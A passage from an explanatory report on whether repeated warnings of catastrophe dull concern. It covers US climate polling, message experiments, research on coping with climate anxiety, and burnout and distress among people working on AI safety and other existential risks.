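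Opinion can also change too quickly for slow fatigue to be the cause. The share of Americans who thought the news exaggerated warming fell from 41% to 32% between March 2025 and March 2026, despite another year of warnings, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026). Gallup, which ran the poll, suggests that President Trump's reversal of climate policy made people think the problem was being neglected. Nordhaus wrote in his 2024 essay that Americans tend to lean against the party in power, and so support climate action more under Republican presidents. This could explain some of the drop in belief after Barack Obama took office in 2009, but not the part that came before.

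Nordhaus also argued in that essay that decades of alarm had achieved nothing, because 61% of Americans worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming, compared with 63% in 1989. By 2026 the figure was 66%, so campaigners had made little progress, but the public had not stopped caring.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans has widened greatly, which the overall averages don't show. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans worried a great deal about climate change. Since 2017 the averages have been 69% and 11%, and in 2026 only 6% of Republicans were that worried. In the early 2000s most people in both parties thought human activity was the main cause of warming. Now 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans think so.

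So belief fell among Republicans and stayed down. Nordhaus and Shellenberger had warned of something like this in 2009, when they wrote that alarmed campaigners lose a conservative or moderate for every liberal they win over. They were half right, because independents, the closest group in the polls to moderates, became more worried, rising from an average of 29% to 45%. People in both parties heard the warnings, so repetition alone can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. Cues from party leaders can explain it, and so can system justification, if conservatives are more attached to the existing order. Polls can't separate the two explanations, because the politicians who dismissed the warnings were speaking to those same conservatives.

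### What gloomy messages do to effort

The largest experiment on frightening climate messages measured both belief and engagement. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) recruited 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023 and randomly assigned each to one of eleven short exercises or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One exercise was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, designed to cause negative emotions.

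Participants then rated how accurate they found four statements, including that climate change is a serious threat to humanity and that action is necessary to avoid a global catastrophe. They rated their support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task to fund real trees. Each page had 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for every page finished, up to eight.

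The gloomy message had different effects on these outcomes:

- None of the eleven exercises lowered average belief, which was already high, at about 86 out of 100.
- The gloomy message did not reduce average support for climate policies, but it did reduce support among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate.
- It raised willingness to share the information by 12.1%, more than any other exercise, and it did so even among people who mostly didn't believe in climate change.
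- People who had read it planted fewer trees than the control group.

The first result is strong evidence against the idea that dire messages make people in general doubt the science. The second is the closest result here to the backlash that Nordhaus and Shellenberger described, though it concerns attitudes to policies. A sceptic who reads a frightening message may become more hostile to carbon taxes without changing her mind about the climate.

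People may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of patience, rather than because they were discouraged. They had expected a fifteen-minute survey, and the exercises that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each exercise took, some negative effects remained, while five other exercises, not including the gloomy message, now appeared to increase planting.

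Some of the researchers went further than their paper in an article for the website Resilience. They imagined someone who believes that everyone is doomed, posts catastrophic memes for clicks and stays on the couch on election day, and said this was "pretty much what we found". The paper gives helplessness only as one possible explanation. It also reports that people who were willing to share the climate information tended to plant more trees, including within the group that read the gloomy message, so people who post but don't act are probably not typical.

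A newer experiment suggests that hopeful messages are better at getting people to campaign. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 short exercises on 31,324 Americans and measured public, political and financial support for climate action. The most consistently effective exercise stressed that people can succeed by acting together and that taking part feels good. This fits research on fear appeals, which finds that warnings work better when people believe they can do something about the danger.

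But good news can reduce motivation if it makes the danger look smaller. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that people who read an optimistic message about progress on carbon emissions saw less risk and felt less distress than people who read a pessimistic one, and this weakened their motivation to act. Hope about what people can achieve together seems to help, but reassurance that the problem is already shrinking may not.

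These experiments, like most on fear appeals, measured quick reactions to a single message, so they would miss fatigue that takes years to build up. But the participants had already heard about climate change for most of their lives. If long exposure had made people immune to frightening messages, the gloomy one should not have increased sharing so much.

Some people disengage because they think it is too late. In a spring 2025 survey summarised in the *Report on Climate and the American mind*, 60% of Americans disagreed that it is already too late to do anything about global warming, and 55% disagreed that one person's actions make no difference. That leaves 40% who did not reject the first idea and 45% who did not reject the second. If people think it is too late, apocalyptic warnings presumably haven't made them doubt the science.

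### Belief, worry and attention in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from a survey that Yale and George Mason universities have run since 2008. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68% of 1,068 Americans interviewed in April 2026 thought global warming was happening and 16% thought it was not. Five months earlier, 72% had thought it was happening, according to a summary by NCSE, a science education group, also titled *Climate Change in the American Mind*. Each survey has a margin of error of about three points, so the four-point difference could be chance.

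Other polls also show fairly stable beliefs about the climate, though the percentages depend on how the question is worded. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reported that 48% of Americans blamed human activity for warming and 12% saw no evidence of it, and that both figures had been stable for about a decade. Gallup found that 64% blamed human activity, but its question made people choose between pollution and natural changes.

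None of these questions measures how likely people think a catastrophe is. The closest pollsters usually come is to ask whether people expect serious harm in their own lifetimes. YouGov (2026) found in February that nearly half of Americans expected to see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetimes. Gallup has asked for longer whether warming will be a serious threat in people's lifetimes. The share who thought so rose from the mid-30s in percentage terms in the 2010s to the mid-40s, and the share who thought it would not was 51% in 2025, the lowest on record, as Mahoning Matters reported. After decades of warnings, more Americans expected serious harm than before. They also had more evidence to go on, since 63% now said the effects had already begun.

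Attention followed a different pattern. Zhang reported the Yale and George Mason survey results for the news site Truthout after a summer of climate disasters in 2021, when worry was at its highest. The table compares the highs of 2021 and 2022 with the April 2026 survey.

| | 2021 or 2022 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hear about global warming in the media at least once a month | 57% | 39% |
| Hear people they know talk about it at least once a month | 25% | 17% |
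| Think it is harming people in the United States now | 55% | 47% |
| At least somewhat worried about it | 70% | 66% |

Attention fell much further than worry. Belief that warming is happening has stayed roughly steady, but fewer people think it is already hurting Americans, and the share who are "very worried" has fallen from 35% to 29%. These smaller declines may be a result of hearing less about warming, because someone who seldom hears about floods and fires has less reason to think that people are being harmed now. People also talk about warming less. In 2026, 69% of Americans said they rarely or never discussed it with family and friends, and they outnumbered those who did by the widest margin in ten years.

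About half of Americans now hear about global warming in the media only several times a year or less, so it would be odd to call this fatigue from too many warnings. Worry was also highest when people heard about the subject most, although the disasters of 2021 probably increased both. Covering Climate Now's *Americans Care About Climate Change More Than You Think* (2026) says that climate change has become less visible in American news while the public still wants to hear about it.

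Leiserowitz and colleagues give some support to that last point. About three quarters of Americans said they were at least "a little" interested in stories about the causes of warming or its effects on their community. But it is easy to tell a pollster that you are a little interested. Editors may have cut their climate coverage because readers had stopped clicking on it, in which case some of the audience had grown tired first. Records of what people read before the coverage declined would be better evidence than a survey.

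## How do people cope with climate anxiety, and which ways of coping go with withdrawal?

People who cope with climate change by playing it down tend to do less about it. Those who look for something useful to do are usually more active, but also more worried. People who draw on hope and trust in others mostly stay active too, and are less distressed. These findings come mainly from questionnaires that young people filled in once, in which a low estimate of the danger often counts as a way of coping. The findings are therefore poor evidence that coping makes people think a catastrophe less likely.

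### Three ways of coping

The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman set out the best-known theory of coping in 1984. They defined coping as the efforts people make, in thought or behaviour, to manage the demands on them. These efforts count as coping whether or not they succeed, and they include avoiding or accepting a problem as well as solving it. But they have to be conscious, unlike the kind of numbing that Lifton thought people were unaware of.

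Lazarus and Folkman distinguished two kinds of coping. In problem-focused coping, a person works on the problem, for example by finding out what she can do about it. In emotion-focused coping, she tries to get rid of the bad feelings through avoidance, distance or something like denial. With everyday troubles, problem-focused coping usually leaves people better off and emotion-focused coping does not, at least in the long run. But denial can help for a short time after a sudden death, and working on a problem can add to a person's distress when she can't control it.

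Folkman later described a third kind, meaning-focused coping, which suits people who can neither solve a problem nor walk away from it, such as someone nursing a dying partner. They draw on their values and beliefs, or look at the situation differently, which gives them some good feelings alongside the bad ones.

Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, thought climate change was a problem of this sort because it needs people to act even though nobody can solve it alone or soon. She began by asking young Swedes to describe in their own words how they dealt with it. *Understanding the Spectrum of Anxiety Responses to Climate Change*, a systematic review, lists what 348 of them told her. Some planned or took action, alone or with others. Some played the threat down, distracted themselves or turned to other people for support. Others put the problem in historical perspective, or trusted in science,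 politics or religion. One university student, whom Ojala (2025) quotes in *Webinar 10 Psychology and Climate*, tried to think positively: "Nobody can do everything, but everyone can do a little".

### Swedish children and teenagers

In late 2009 Ojala turned these answers into a questionnaire for 293 Swedish 12-year-olds, described in *How do children cope with global climate change?* (Ojala, 2012). The children marked how true each statement was of what they did or thought when something reminded them of climate change. The problem-focused statements included "I think about what I myself can do", and the meaning-focused ones included "I trust scientists to come up with a solution in the future". The emotion-focused ones played down the threat or expressed a lack of interest in it.

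Ojala then compared the answers with whether the children believed they could help, how often they did things like recycling or cycling to school, and how anxious or unhappy they had felt in the past week. The table gives the correlations.

| Way of coping | Efficacy | Environmental behaviour | Anxious or low mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-focused | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Meaning-focused | 0.43 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
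| Emotion-focused | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.16 |

The figure of 0.70 partly reflects overlap between the questions. Talking to family and friends about how to help counted as problem-focused coping, while trying to get friends to care more about the environment counted as behaviour. A child who often urged family and friends to help would have scored highly on both.

Problem-focused children were also a little more anxious and unhappy in everyday life, apparently because they worried more about the climate. When Ojala controlled for that worry, the correlation with low mood fell from 0.19 to 0.03. Looking for things to do may have frightened the children, who had little control over how their families lived. Or some children may have been anxious in general, including about the climate, and looked for solutions because they were worried. Ojala considered both explanations, but one survey isn't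 enough to tell which is right.

Meaning-focused coping seemed to remove the link between problem-focused coping and lower mood. The link was clear among children who used little meaning-focused coping (a standardised coefficient of 0.44), but among those who used a lot, the coefficient was only 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Optimism about the climate made a similar difference.

Older pupils gave much the same answers. In *Coping with Climate Change among Adolescents*, Ojala (2013) surveyed 321 teenagers and again found that problem-focused coping went with low mood, and that worry explained the link. Teenagers who played the threat down did less for the environment, even after she accounted for their values and gender. *Young People's Coping Strategies Concerning Climate Change* (Ojala and Bengtsson, 2019) found this second link among 705 older adolescents too. Ojala also cites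 a 1986 study with a somewhat similar result for teenagers and the nuclear threat, so the pattern isn't peculiar to the climate.

### When thinking the danger is small counts as coping

The emotion-focused scale is the one that goes with withdrawal, so it matters what its six statements actually ask.

| Statement | What a child who agrees is expressing |
|---|---|
| The problem is exaggerated | A low estimate of the danger |
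| Nothing serious will happen in my lifetime | A low estimate of the chance of serious harm within several decades |
| It doesn't concern people living in Sweden | A low estimate of the harm at home |
| It is a good thing, because summers will be warmer | A favourable view of the consequences |
| I can't be bothered to care | Little worry or interest |
| I don't care, since I don't know much about it | Little worry or interest, with a reason |

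Four of the scale's six statements are opinions about how likely or how bad the harm is, and the other two come close to describing disengagement. None is about being afraid or doing anything to feel less afraid. Young people had told Ojala that they distracted themselves and avoided the subject, but the scale has no statement about either.

Two imaginary Swedish girls, Elin and Maja, illustrate a problem with the scale. Elin has never lost sleep over the climate. She believes claims that the danger is exaggerated, so she marks the first four statements "completely true" and the last two in the middle, for an average of 4.3 out of 5. Maja thinks climate change will ruin her life, lies awake over it, and leaves the room when the news comes on. She cares a great deal and doesn't think anyone is exaggerating, so she marks all six "not true at all" and scores 1. On this scale, Elin therefore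 appears to do a lot of emotion-focused coping and Maja none, even though only Maja is afraid.

The same problem would arise with adults. The half of Americans who tell Gallup that global warming won't be a serious threat in their lifetimes would all get a higher emotion-focused coping score for that answer, even those who had never worried about it.

So the scale can't support a claim that coping lowers people's estimates of risk. If the people who scored highest on emotion-focused coping also gave the lowest estimates of the chance of a climate catastrophe, both measures would reflect the same belief that the danger is small. The correlation would appear even if nobody in the sample had ever been frightened or tried to calm down.

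The scale also makes it hard to interpret the link with withdrawal. Children who scored highly did less for the environment. Some may have sincerely believed that nothing serious would happen, and so seen no reason to do more. Others may have talked themselves out of their fear, but the two groups might give identical answers.

Ojala had some reason to call these answers coping. In the instructions, she mentioned that people can feel worried or upset about climate change, and she asked about the moments when something brings it to mind. She also found that children who played the threat down had slightly better moods, and took this as a sign that they were managing their emotions rather than just holding a "cold" opinion. But the correlation was only −0.16, and a cold opinion could also produce it, because a child who thinks the danger is small has less reason to be unhappy.

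Other researchers have since given the scale names that imply more. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention*, a trial in elementary schools, calls it "avoidance coping" and gives as its sample statement the one about nothing serious happening in the child's lifetime. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*, a survey study, uses "avoidant coping" for statements taken or adapted from Ojala's work. Readers who see only these labels will picture someone like Maja, but the people with high scores may be more like Elin.

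Interviews are better at finding people like Maja. In *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end*, Zaremba, Kulesza and colleagues (2022) talked at length with 40 Poles who were strongly concerned about climate change, including scientists and activists. Some of those who felt threatened, or thought the cause was lost, avoided information about climate change because they took the danger so seriously. The same behavior could also count as different kinds of coping. Zaremba and colleagues classed joining in climate action as emotion-focused coping when people used it against hopelessness, and as problem-focused coping when they were angry at corporations.

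To test for the denial that Witte's model of fear control predicts, researchers would have to measure how likely people think a catastrophe is separately from how they cope with the fear of it. They could ask people for a probability, then ask how often they switch off the news or tell themselves not to think about it.

### Students with more and less exposure

The British study *Climate anxiety, coping strategies and planning for the future* (Daeninck, Kioupi and Vercammen, 2023) allows a rough comparison between people who hear about climate change through their work and people who mostly don't. In the summer of 2022, 249 students on environmental degrees and 224 on other degrees completed Ojala's coping scale and a climate anxiety questionnaire.

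The environmental students were more anxious, averaging 26.8 against 21.3 on a scale that runs from 13 to 65. Nearly everyone in both groups agreed that climate change was real. If regular exposure eventually reduces worry, these students had not yet reached that stage. However, worried people may be more likely to choose an environmental degree, and nobody asked the students how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

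The environmental students who played the threat down (emotion-focused coping) were somewhat less likely to look for ways to help (problem-focused coping), with a correlation of −0.31 between the two. The correlation was −0.40 among the other students. The two groups differed more in how emotion-focused coping related to anxiety. The other students who played the threat down were less anxious, with a correlation of −0.34, while the correlation among the environmental students was 0.12, which is not statistically significant.

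Playing the threat down may calm people, but the correlation of −0.34 doesn't prove it, because a single survey can't distinguish students who talked themselves into calm from those who were calm all along. As Daeninck and colleagues acknowledge, students who weren't worried to begin with may have seen no reason to take the subject seriously. Politics could also produce the correlation, if students on the right are both less anxious and readier to say that the problem is exaggerated. And because the statements are mostly opinions about the danger, part of the correlation may only show that people are less anxious about things they don't think are dangerous.

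The missing correlation among the environmental students is harder to explain. Daeninck and colleagues speculate that these students can't escape gloomy material in their courses and were worn out after the pandemic, so they turned to avoidance. If so, some of those who agreed with the statements may have been anxious people reassuring themselves, and their anxiety would offset the calm of those who sincerely thought the danger was small. But very few students agreed with the statements. The average emotion-focused score was 1.6 out of 5 in the environmental group and 1.3 in the other, so we can learn little from the study about people who have really withdrawn.

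### Does anxiety lead to action, paralysis or neither?

People who are more anxious about the climate generally do more about it. The largest review so far, led by Clara Kühner, combined 94 studies with 170,747 participants in 27 countries, according to *Study* (2025), a press release on the German science news service idw. Climate anxiety went with lower well-being, but also with more individual and collective action and more support for climate policies. It was higher in people who often encountered information about climate change, and Carbon Brief's *What is climate anxiety* gives scientists, journalists and teachers as examples. Habituation would predict lower anxiety in these people, though anxious people may also seek out more information.

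Some of the link between anxiety and action may come from the survey questions, as it did with coping. *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students*, an analysis of American data, looked separately at the four parts of a common anxiety scale. "Behavioral engagement", which measures motivation to act, best predicted environmental behaviour. The parts about distress and trouble functioning had weaker links with behaviour, and these links depended on the statistical model.

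Comparisons over time are more useful, and a few now exist. *Climate-change worry among two cohorts of late adolescents* (Wullenkord and Ojala, 2023) compared Swedish high school students surveyed in 2010 with others surveyed in 2019 and 2020. The samples had 321 and 480 students, according to *Heightened climate change concerns in adolescents linked to lower life satisfaction* (Hedrih, 2023), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost. Worry was more common in the later group. In both groups, worried students were more pessimistic about the climate and did more for the environment. The connection between worrying and looking for solutions was weaker among students who distanced themselves from the subject.

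Swedish teenagers were no calmer in 2019 than in 2010, despite nearly another decade of warnings. This is only weak evidence against habituation, though, because the two surveys covered different teenagers, each of whom had been old enough to follow the news for only a few years. Someone who was 17 in 2010 might well have stopped worrying by 2019, but she would have been too old for the second survey.

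Panel studies question the same people repeatedly, which helps show whether anxiety changes behaviour or behaviour changes anxiety. *Do Climate Anxiety and Pro-Environmental Behaviour Affect One Another?* (McLean, 2024) surveyed 700 adults in Australia and New Zealand five times, a month apart. Its statistical model compared people with their own usual level instead of with each other. If anxiety prompts action, people who are more anxious than usual one month should do more than usual for the environment the next. If anxiety paralyses people, they should do less. If acting relieves anxiety, people who do more than usual one month should be less anxious the next.

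McLean found none of these effects. This suggests that anxiety and action are correlated because some people tend to be both anxious and active, and that becoming more anxious doesn't change what a person does. But hardly anyone in the sample was very anxious, so McLean could not have seen much paralysis if it only affects people in severe distress. A month may also be too short an interval, since despair might take years to make someone give up.

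*The bidirectional relationship between interpersonal climate change discussion and climate change anxiety*, a study in the United States and China, found that more anxious people later talked about climate change more, and that people who talked about it more were later more anxious. Unlike McLean, the researchers had only two rounds of questions and couldn't separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that the common advice to talk about your fears will make you less afraid.

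The longest of these studies tracked Australian adolescents for eight years. According to NAAEE's *Climate change-related worry among Australian adolescents*, a summary by an environmental education association, three quarters were at least moderately worried throughout. Compared with those whose worry was moderate, adolescents whose worry stayed high or rose followed news and politics more closely, while those whose worry fell steeply followed them less closely.

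In this research, that last group most resembles Ruth, the campaigner whose worry and hours both collapsed in a year. They stopped worrying and ended up less engaged than their peers. It is unclear from the summary whether they lost their worry first and then their interest, or stopped following the news and then had less to worry about. It is also unclear whether they had come to think climate change was less dangerous.

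### Hope, trust and company

Judging by Ojala's surveys, meaning-focused coping is the most promising way of staying engaged, but it has its own measurement problem because several of the survey statements are forecasts. Children who trust scientists to find a solution, or who think humanity can fix all its problems, presumably think a catastrophe is less likely than other children do. In the 2012 study, meaning-focused coping correlated at 0.61 with optimism about the climate.

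Yet these children were more active than average, while the children who thought the problem was exaggerated were less active. Thinking that catastrophe is unlikely can therefore go with either engagement or withdrawal, perhaps depending on why a person thinks so. People who expect the danger to be overcome have a reason to help, unless they trust others to do all the work, whereas people who see no danger have no reason to help. NAAEE's *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues* similarly distinguishes hope based on denial from "constructive hope", which combines understanding that the problem is serious with seeing achievable ways to address it. Young people with constructive hope did more for the environment.

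Acting with other people may also make the worry easier to bear. Ojala's problem-focused statements asked children mostly about what they could do themselves, which is a lot of responsibility for a 12-year-old. The University of Helsinki's *Broadest study to date on climate change distress among Finnish adolescents*, based on research that followed adolescents for up to three years, says that environmental behaviour alone can increase distress because no individual can solve climate change. It recommends building young people's trust in what communities can do.

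The most direct evidence on collective action comes from Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026). In *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*, they surveyed 151 environmental activists and volunteers in the UK, and 90 other young people, three times over a year. The activists and volunteers started out with higher well-being than the others, but climate change distressed them more and interfered more with their daily lives.

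Over the first six months, their climate distress rose compared with the other group's, and so did their well-being, hope and sense of connection to other people. By twelve months, their distress and impairment had fallen below where they started, again compared with the other group, and their well-being was still higher. If this is right, activism would seem upsetting in a survey taken after six months but helpful in one taken after a year.

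The study doesn't show what happens when someone starts activism, because people chose their own group and the activists were already active before the first survey. Only 127 of the 241 people answered the last survey. Thompson and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of people who tended to drop out, but they couldn't adjust for exhaustion that began after the first survey. They also compared people by the group they had chosen at the start, so an activist whose distress fell because she had quit would still count as an activist who felt better.

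People whose hope and social connection had grown most by six months tended to report more climate distress at the end of the year, so neither seems to have worked by calming people down. The sample was fewer than a hundred people, but the result fits the idea that meaning-focused coping helps people carry on while worried rather than getting rid of the worry.

Thompson and colleagues also held discussion groups, in which activists said that anger and fear motivated them and that being among like-minded people made the subject less isolating, though some also mentioned burnout. Young people who weren't involved more often talked about feeling powerless. One had wanted to do much more when she was younger, "when I still felt, like, there was hope", but had since read more bad news and come to feel doomed. Another was no longer especially angry because the problem had been going on for a while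 and was "kind of like it's expected". A third said that after a while she didn't really think about it that much. None of the three said the danger had turned out smaller than they had thought.

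## What happens to people who work on a catastrophe for years?

Many become exhausted or distressed, and some leave, but there is little sign that they come to think the danger is small. The evidence is patchy, though, and comes mostly from one-off surveys, therapists and resignation letters. Hardly any of it tracks the same people over time or includes their estimates of how likely the catastrophe is.

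### Peace activists and climate scientists

Peace campaigners have worried about burnout for decades. For *The Persistent Activist* (1997), the sociologists James Downton and Paul Wehr asked peace activists in Colorado how they kept going, and compared them with people who had switched causes or dropped out. Those who persisted had fitted activism into their ordinary lives, felt close to a group and found ways to manage burnout. Their circumstances may also have helped, since a flexible job and a sympathetic spouse make it easier to get to meetings.

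Climate scientists have been more open about despair. In May 2024 the Guardian published a survey of scientists who had been senior authors on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The newspaper contacted 843, and 380 replied. Of these, 77% expected the world to warm by at least 2.5°C this century, and only 6% thought warming would stay within the 1.5°C limit that governments had agreed to aim for. Many wrote that they felt hopeless, angry or afraid.

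These scientists had spent much of their careers on the subject and were neither reassured nor numb. Most had presumably kept working. However, the most despairing may have been the most eager to reply, and the survey would have missed anyone who quit before reaching a senior role.

One hint that longer exposure might go with lower estimates is that 52% of respondents under 50 expected at least 3°C of warming, compared with 38% of those over 50. But the two groups grew up in different decades and may work on different parts of the problem, so a single survey can't show whether anyone's forecast fell over time.

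### Eighty people in high-stakes jobs

The best figures on people who work on AI risk come from a survey by Spencer Greenberg's team. Greenberg runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives results for about 80 people who worked on AI safety, other existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future), animal welfare and similar causes.

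| Difficulty | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (feeling like a fraud at work) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent reported six difficulties. Of all respondents, 52% said their difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression.

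People who work on a catastrophe for years most often complain that they can't stop thinking about the danger, which is almost the opposite of apocalypse fatigue. Lifton became a little numb within days of starting his Hiroshima interviews. If these people eventually withdraw, it may be because they never managed to do the same.

The percentages are rough. With 80 respondents, the margin of error on the 45% would be about 11 percentage points either way even if the sample were random. It wasn't, because people chose whether to answer, and a survey about psychological difficulties tends to attract people who have some. If people who had experienced burnout were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true rate would be about 42% instead of 59%. But people who burned out badly enough to leave the field probably never saw the survey.

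Respondents were also fairly new to the work. They were typically between 25 and 45 and had worked in the field for less than ten years, according to the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, the careers charity behind the podcast. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. The results aren't broken down by cause, so worn-out AI researchers can't be distinguished from worn-out animal welfare campaigners.

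Some questions made it hard to report positive effects. One asked how much difficulty the work had caused for people's mental health, with options from "none" to "a lot". A couple of respondents complained that they couldn't say that the work had improved their mental health by largely curing the hopelessness they had felt before.

Greenberg's published results cover worry and engagement but not estimates of risk. Even the figure for hopelessness is ambiguous, because the survey combined it with depression. A respondent who ticked that box might think extinction is nearly certain, or might think it unlikely and be depressed about something else.

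### What therapists see

Luisa Rodriguez, who hosted the podcast, also spoke to a couple of therapists who mainly treat people working on existential risks. They described a rough sequence in which some people start with a high, because they have found something important to do that few others take seriously. Rodriguez had felt this herself and found the ideas as interesting as good science fiction. People can then enter a constant, low-level state of emergency, in which they compulsively check the news and feel they can't slow down.

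Burnout becomes more common the longer people do the work. Some swing between frantic work and collapse or, in one survey respondent's case, between anxious overwork and "deeply burnt out" procrastination. Others become hopeless as they realise that the problem is harder than they had thought. They would presumably state a higher probability of catastrophe while becoming less engaged.

This is the closest thing to a timeline in the evidence on AI risk, but it comes from therapists' impressions of their own patients. People who got used to the danger and slept well had little reason to see a therapist, so these impressions probably leave most of them out.

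Another psychotherapist, who wrote in 2023 about treating people in AI safety, sketched six typical clients. One was a student who thought about AI safety all the time, neglected everything else and burned out. He then became depressed because he could no longer work on it. Another was anxious because nobody could tell her whether she had one year left or five. A third quit his work on ageing because he expected AI either to kill everyone or to cure ageing without his help. He wondered whether to keep flossing his teeth, and had disengaged from nearly everything except AI.

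The sketch most relevant to stated probability describes a computer scientist who found the arguments for extinction risk convincing. Many leading researchers in her field weren't worried, which sometimes made her feel that the problem might not be so serious. Her estimate of the risk could fall because the people around her were calm, even if she hadn't become habituated or weary. She might also be right to lower it, if the calm researchers know something she doesn't.

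Greenberg has an explanation for why people who read about AI every day don't just get used to it. He has a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. Before each trip the friend checks the weather over and over, and if it looks doubtful he cancels or travels another way. So he learns only that flying is safe for someone who keeps checking the weather. Similarly, a researcher who reads every new post about AI may come to feel that she is safe only while she keeps reading.

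Rodriguez pointed out that flying is safe and existential risks are not, but the explanation holds even when the danger is real. A researcher can believe that AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone and still notice that refreshing a news site at midnight does nothing to reduce it. Greenberg guessed offhand that at least 97% of the time, people who check such an article are only reminded of a danger they already knew about. If that is even roughly right, most of the distress comes from repetition and should wear off if people simply habituated.

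### Is it the subject or the job?

People in the field discussed Greenberg's results online in the summer of 2026 and disagreed about the cause. Some blamed the subject. If your work might help prevent extinction, there is always a reason to do another hour of it, and a weekend off can feel like a moral failure. One of Greenberg's respondents wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough."

Others thought the job would be stressful whatever it was about. They compared it to early-career academia, where ambitious young people also work long hours, compete for status and worry about their next contract. In Nature's 2020 survey of more than 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. That is close to Greenberg's 45%, though his figure includes people who had only considered cutting back. A 2021 meta-analysis led by Emily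 Satinsky found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% of doctoral students. Greenberg's 29% isn't directly comparable, because his respondents ticked a box about hopelessness or depression instead of completing a clinical questionnaire.

One person in the discussion added that the first explanation is flattering, because it is more pleasant to blame your suffering on worry about humanity's future than on a disorganised manager and working too late.

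The main reply was that academia is stressful because it is badly paid and insecure, while AI safety has plenty of money. If the two groups are equally miserable, something else must be making AI safety people miserable, and fear of catastrophe is the obvious candidate.

But jobs in a well-funded field can still be insecure. Participants cited an estimate of about 1,100 full-time jobs at AI safety organisations in 2025, and a forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026, many of which last only a few months. MATS, one of the best-known fellowship programmes, has recently accepted 4% to 7% of applicants. When it followed up 18 of its fellows five months after their extended funding ended, three were unemployed. Some fellowships pay well, though, and MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni still work in AI safety.

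The comparison with academia undermines the claim that working on extinction is unusually bad for people. It doesn't show that the subject does no harm, because two jobs can produce similar rates of burnout for different reasons. The effects of the subject and the working conditions may also be hard to separate, even in principle, because someone who believes that AI could kill everyone is more likely to accept a four-month contract in a strange city and then work through the weekend there.

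A better study would compare people who have similar jobs but work on different subjects. Researchers could survey AI safety fellows alongside machine learning researchers who have equally short contracts but don't expect a catastrophe. They could also compare safety researchers on fellowships with those in permanent jobs. If the fellows were much worse off than the permanent staff, job security would be easier to fix than the strain of the subject.

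### Sick leave at the companies and the institute

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, had taken leave or received professional counselling for psychological difficulties. 이 (2026) summarised the story for South Korea's Electronic Times in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"). Four people familiar with the matter pointed to the intense testing before each new release and to how quickly AI was improving and spreading.

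Their account supports both sides of the argument about academia. Testing to a company's release date is an ordinary cause of burnout, but the speed of AI's progress both frightens testers directly and gives them more to test. The report of "several" people on leave is hard to interpret without knowing how many would be on leave at any demanding government office.

Some well-known people have left AI companies for health reasons. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, reports that Lilian Weng was stepping down from Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, because of prolonged stress and poor health. She had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and told colleagues she could no longer keep up the pace a start-up demands. Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI, moved to an informal advisory role after a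 diagnosis of Lyme disease. He said he sometimes slept twelve hours a day without recovering.

According to the article, the cause is a commercial race in which nobody dares to slow down. Neither case is evidence that fear of catastrophe makes people ill, but both show how easily someone could misread a departure. A newspaper reader who heard only that another senior AI researcher had quit in 2026 might assume that she was frightened.

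### Four reasons to leave

People who stop working on a danger may be exhausted, protesting, in despair or no longer convinced. The table lists what we would expect to see in each case.

| Reason for leaving | Stated probability | Worry | Engagement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | No change needed | May be high or dulled | Falls, perhaps only until the person recovers |
| Protest | High enough to object to | Usually high | May rise, outside the organisation |
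| Despair | Very high, or moderate with no hope of changing it | High, or replaced by resignation | Usually falls |
| Changed mind | Falls | Falls | Falls, because there seems less to do |

Jacob Coxon clearly resigned in protest. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026 with a long post on social media. He said the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither was acting responsibly (Fortune, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, helped by company chief executives who called for a slowdown.

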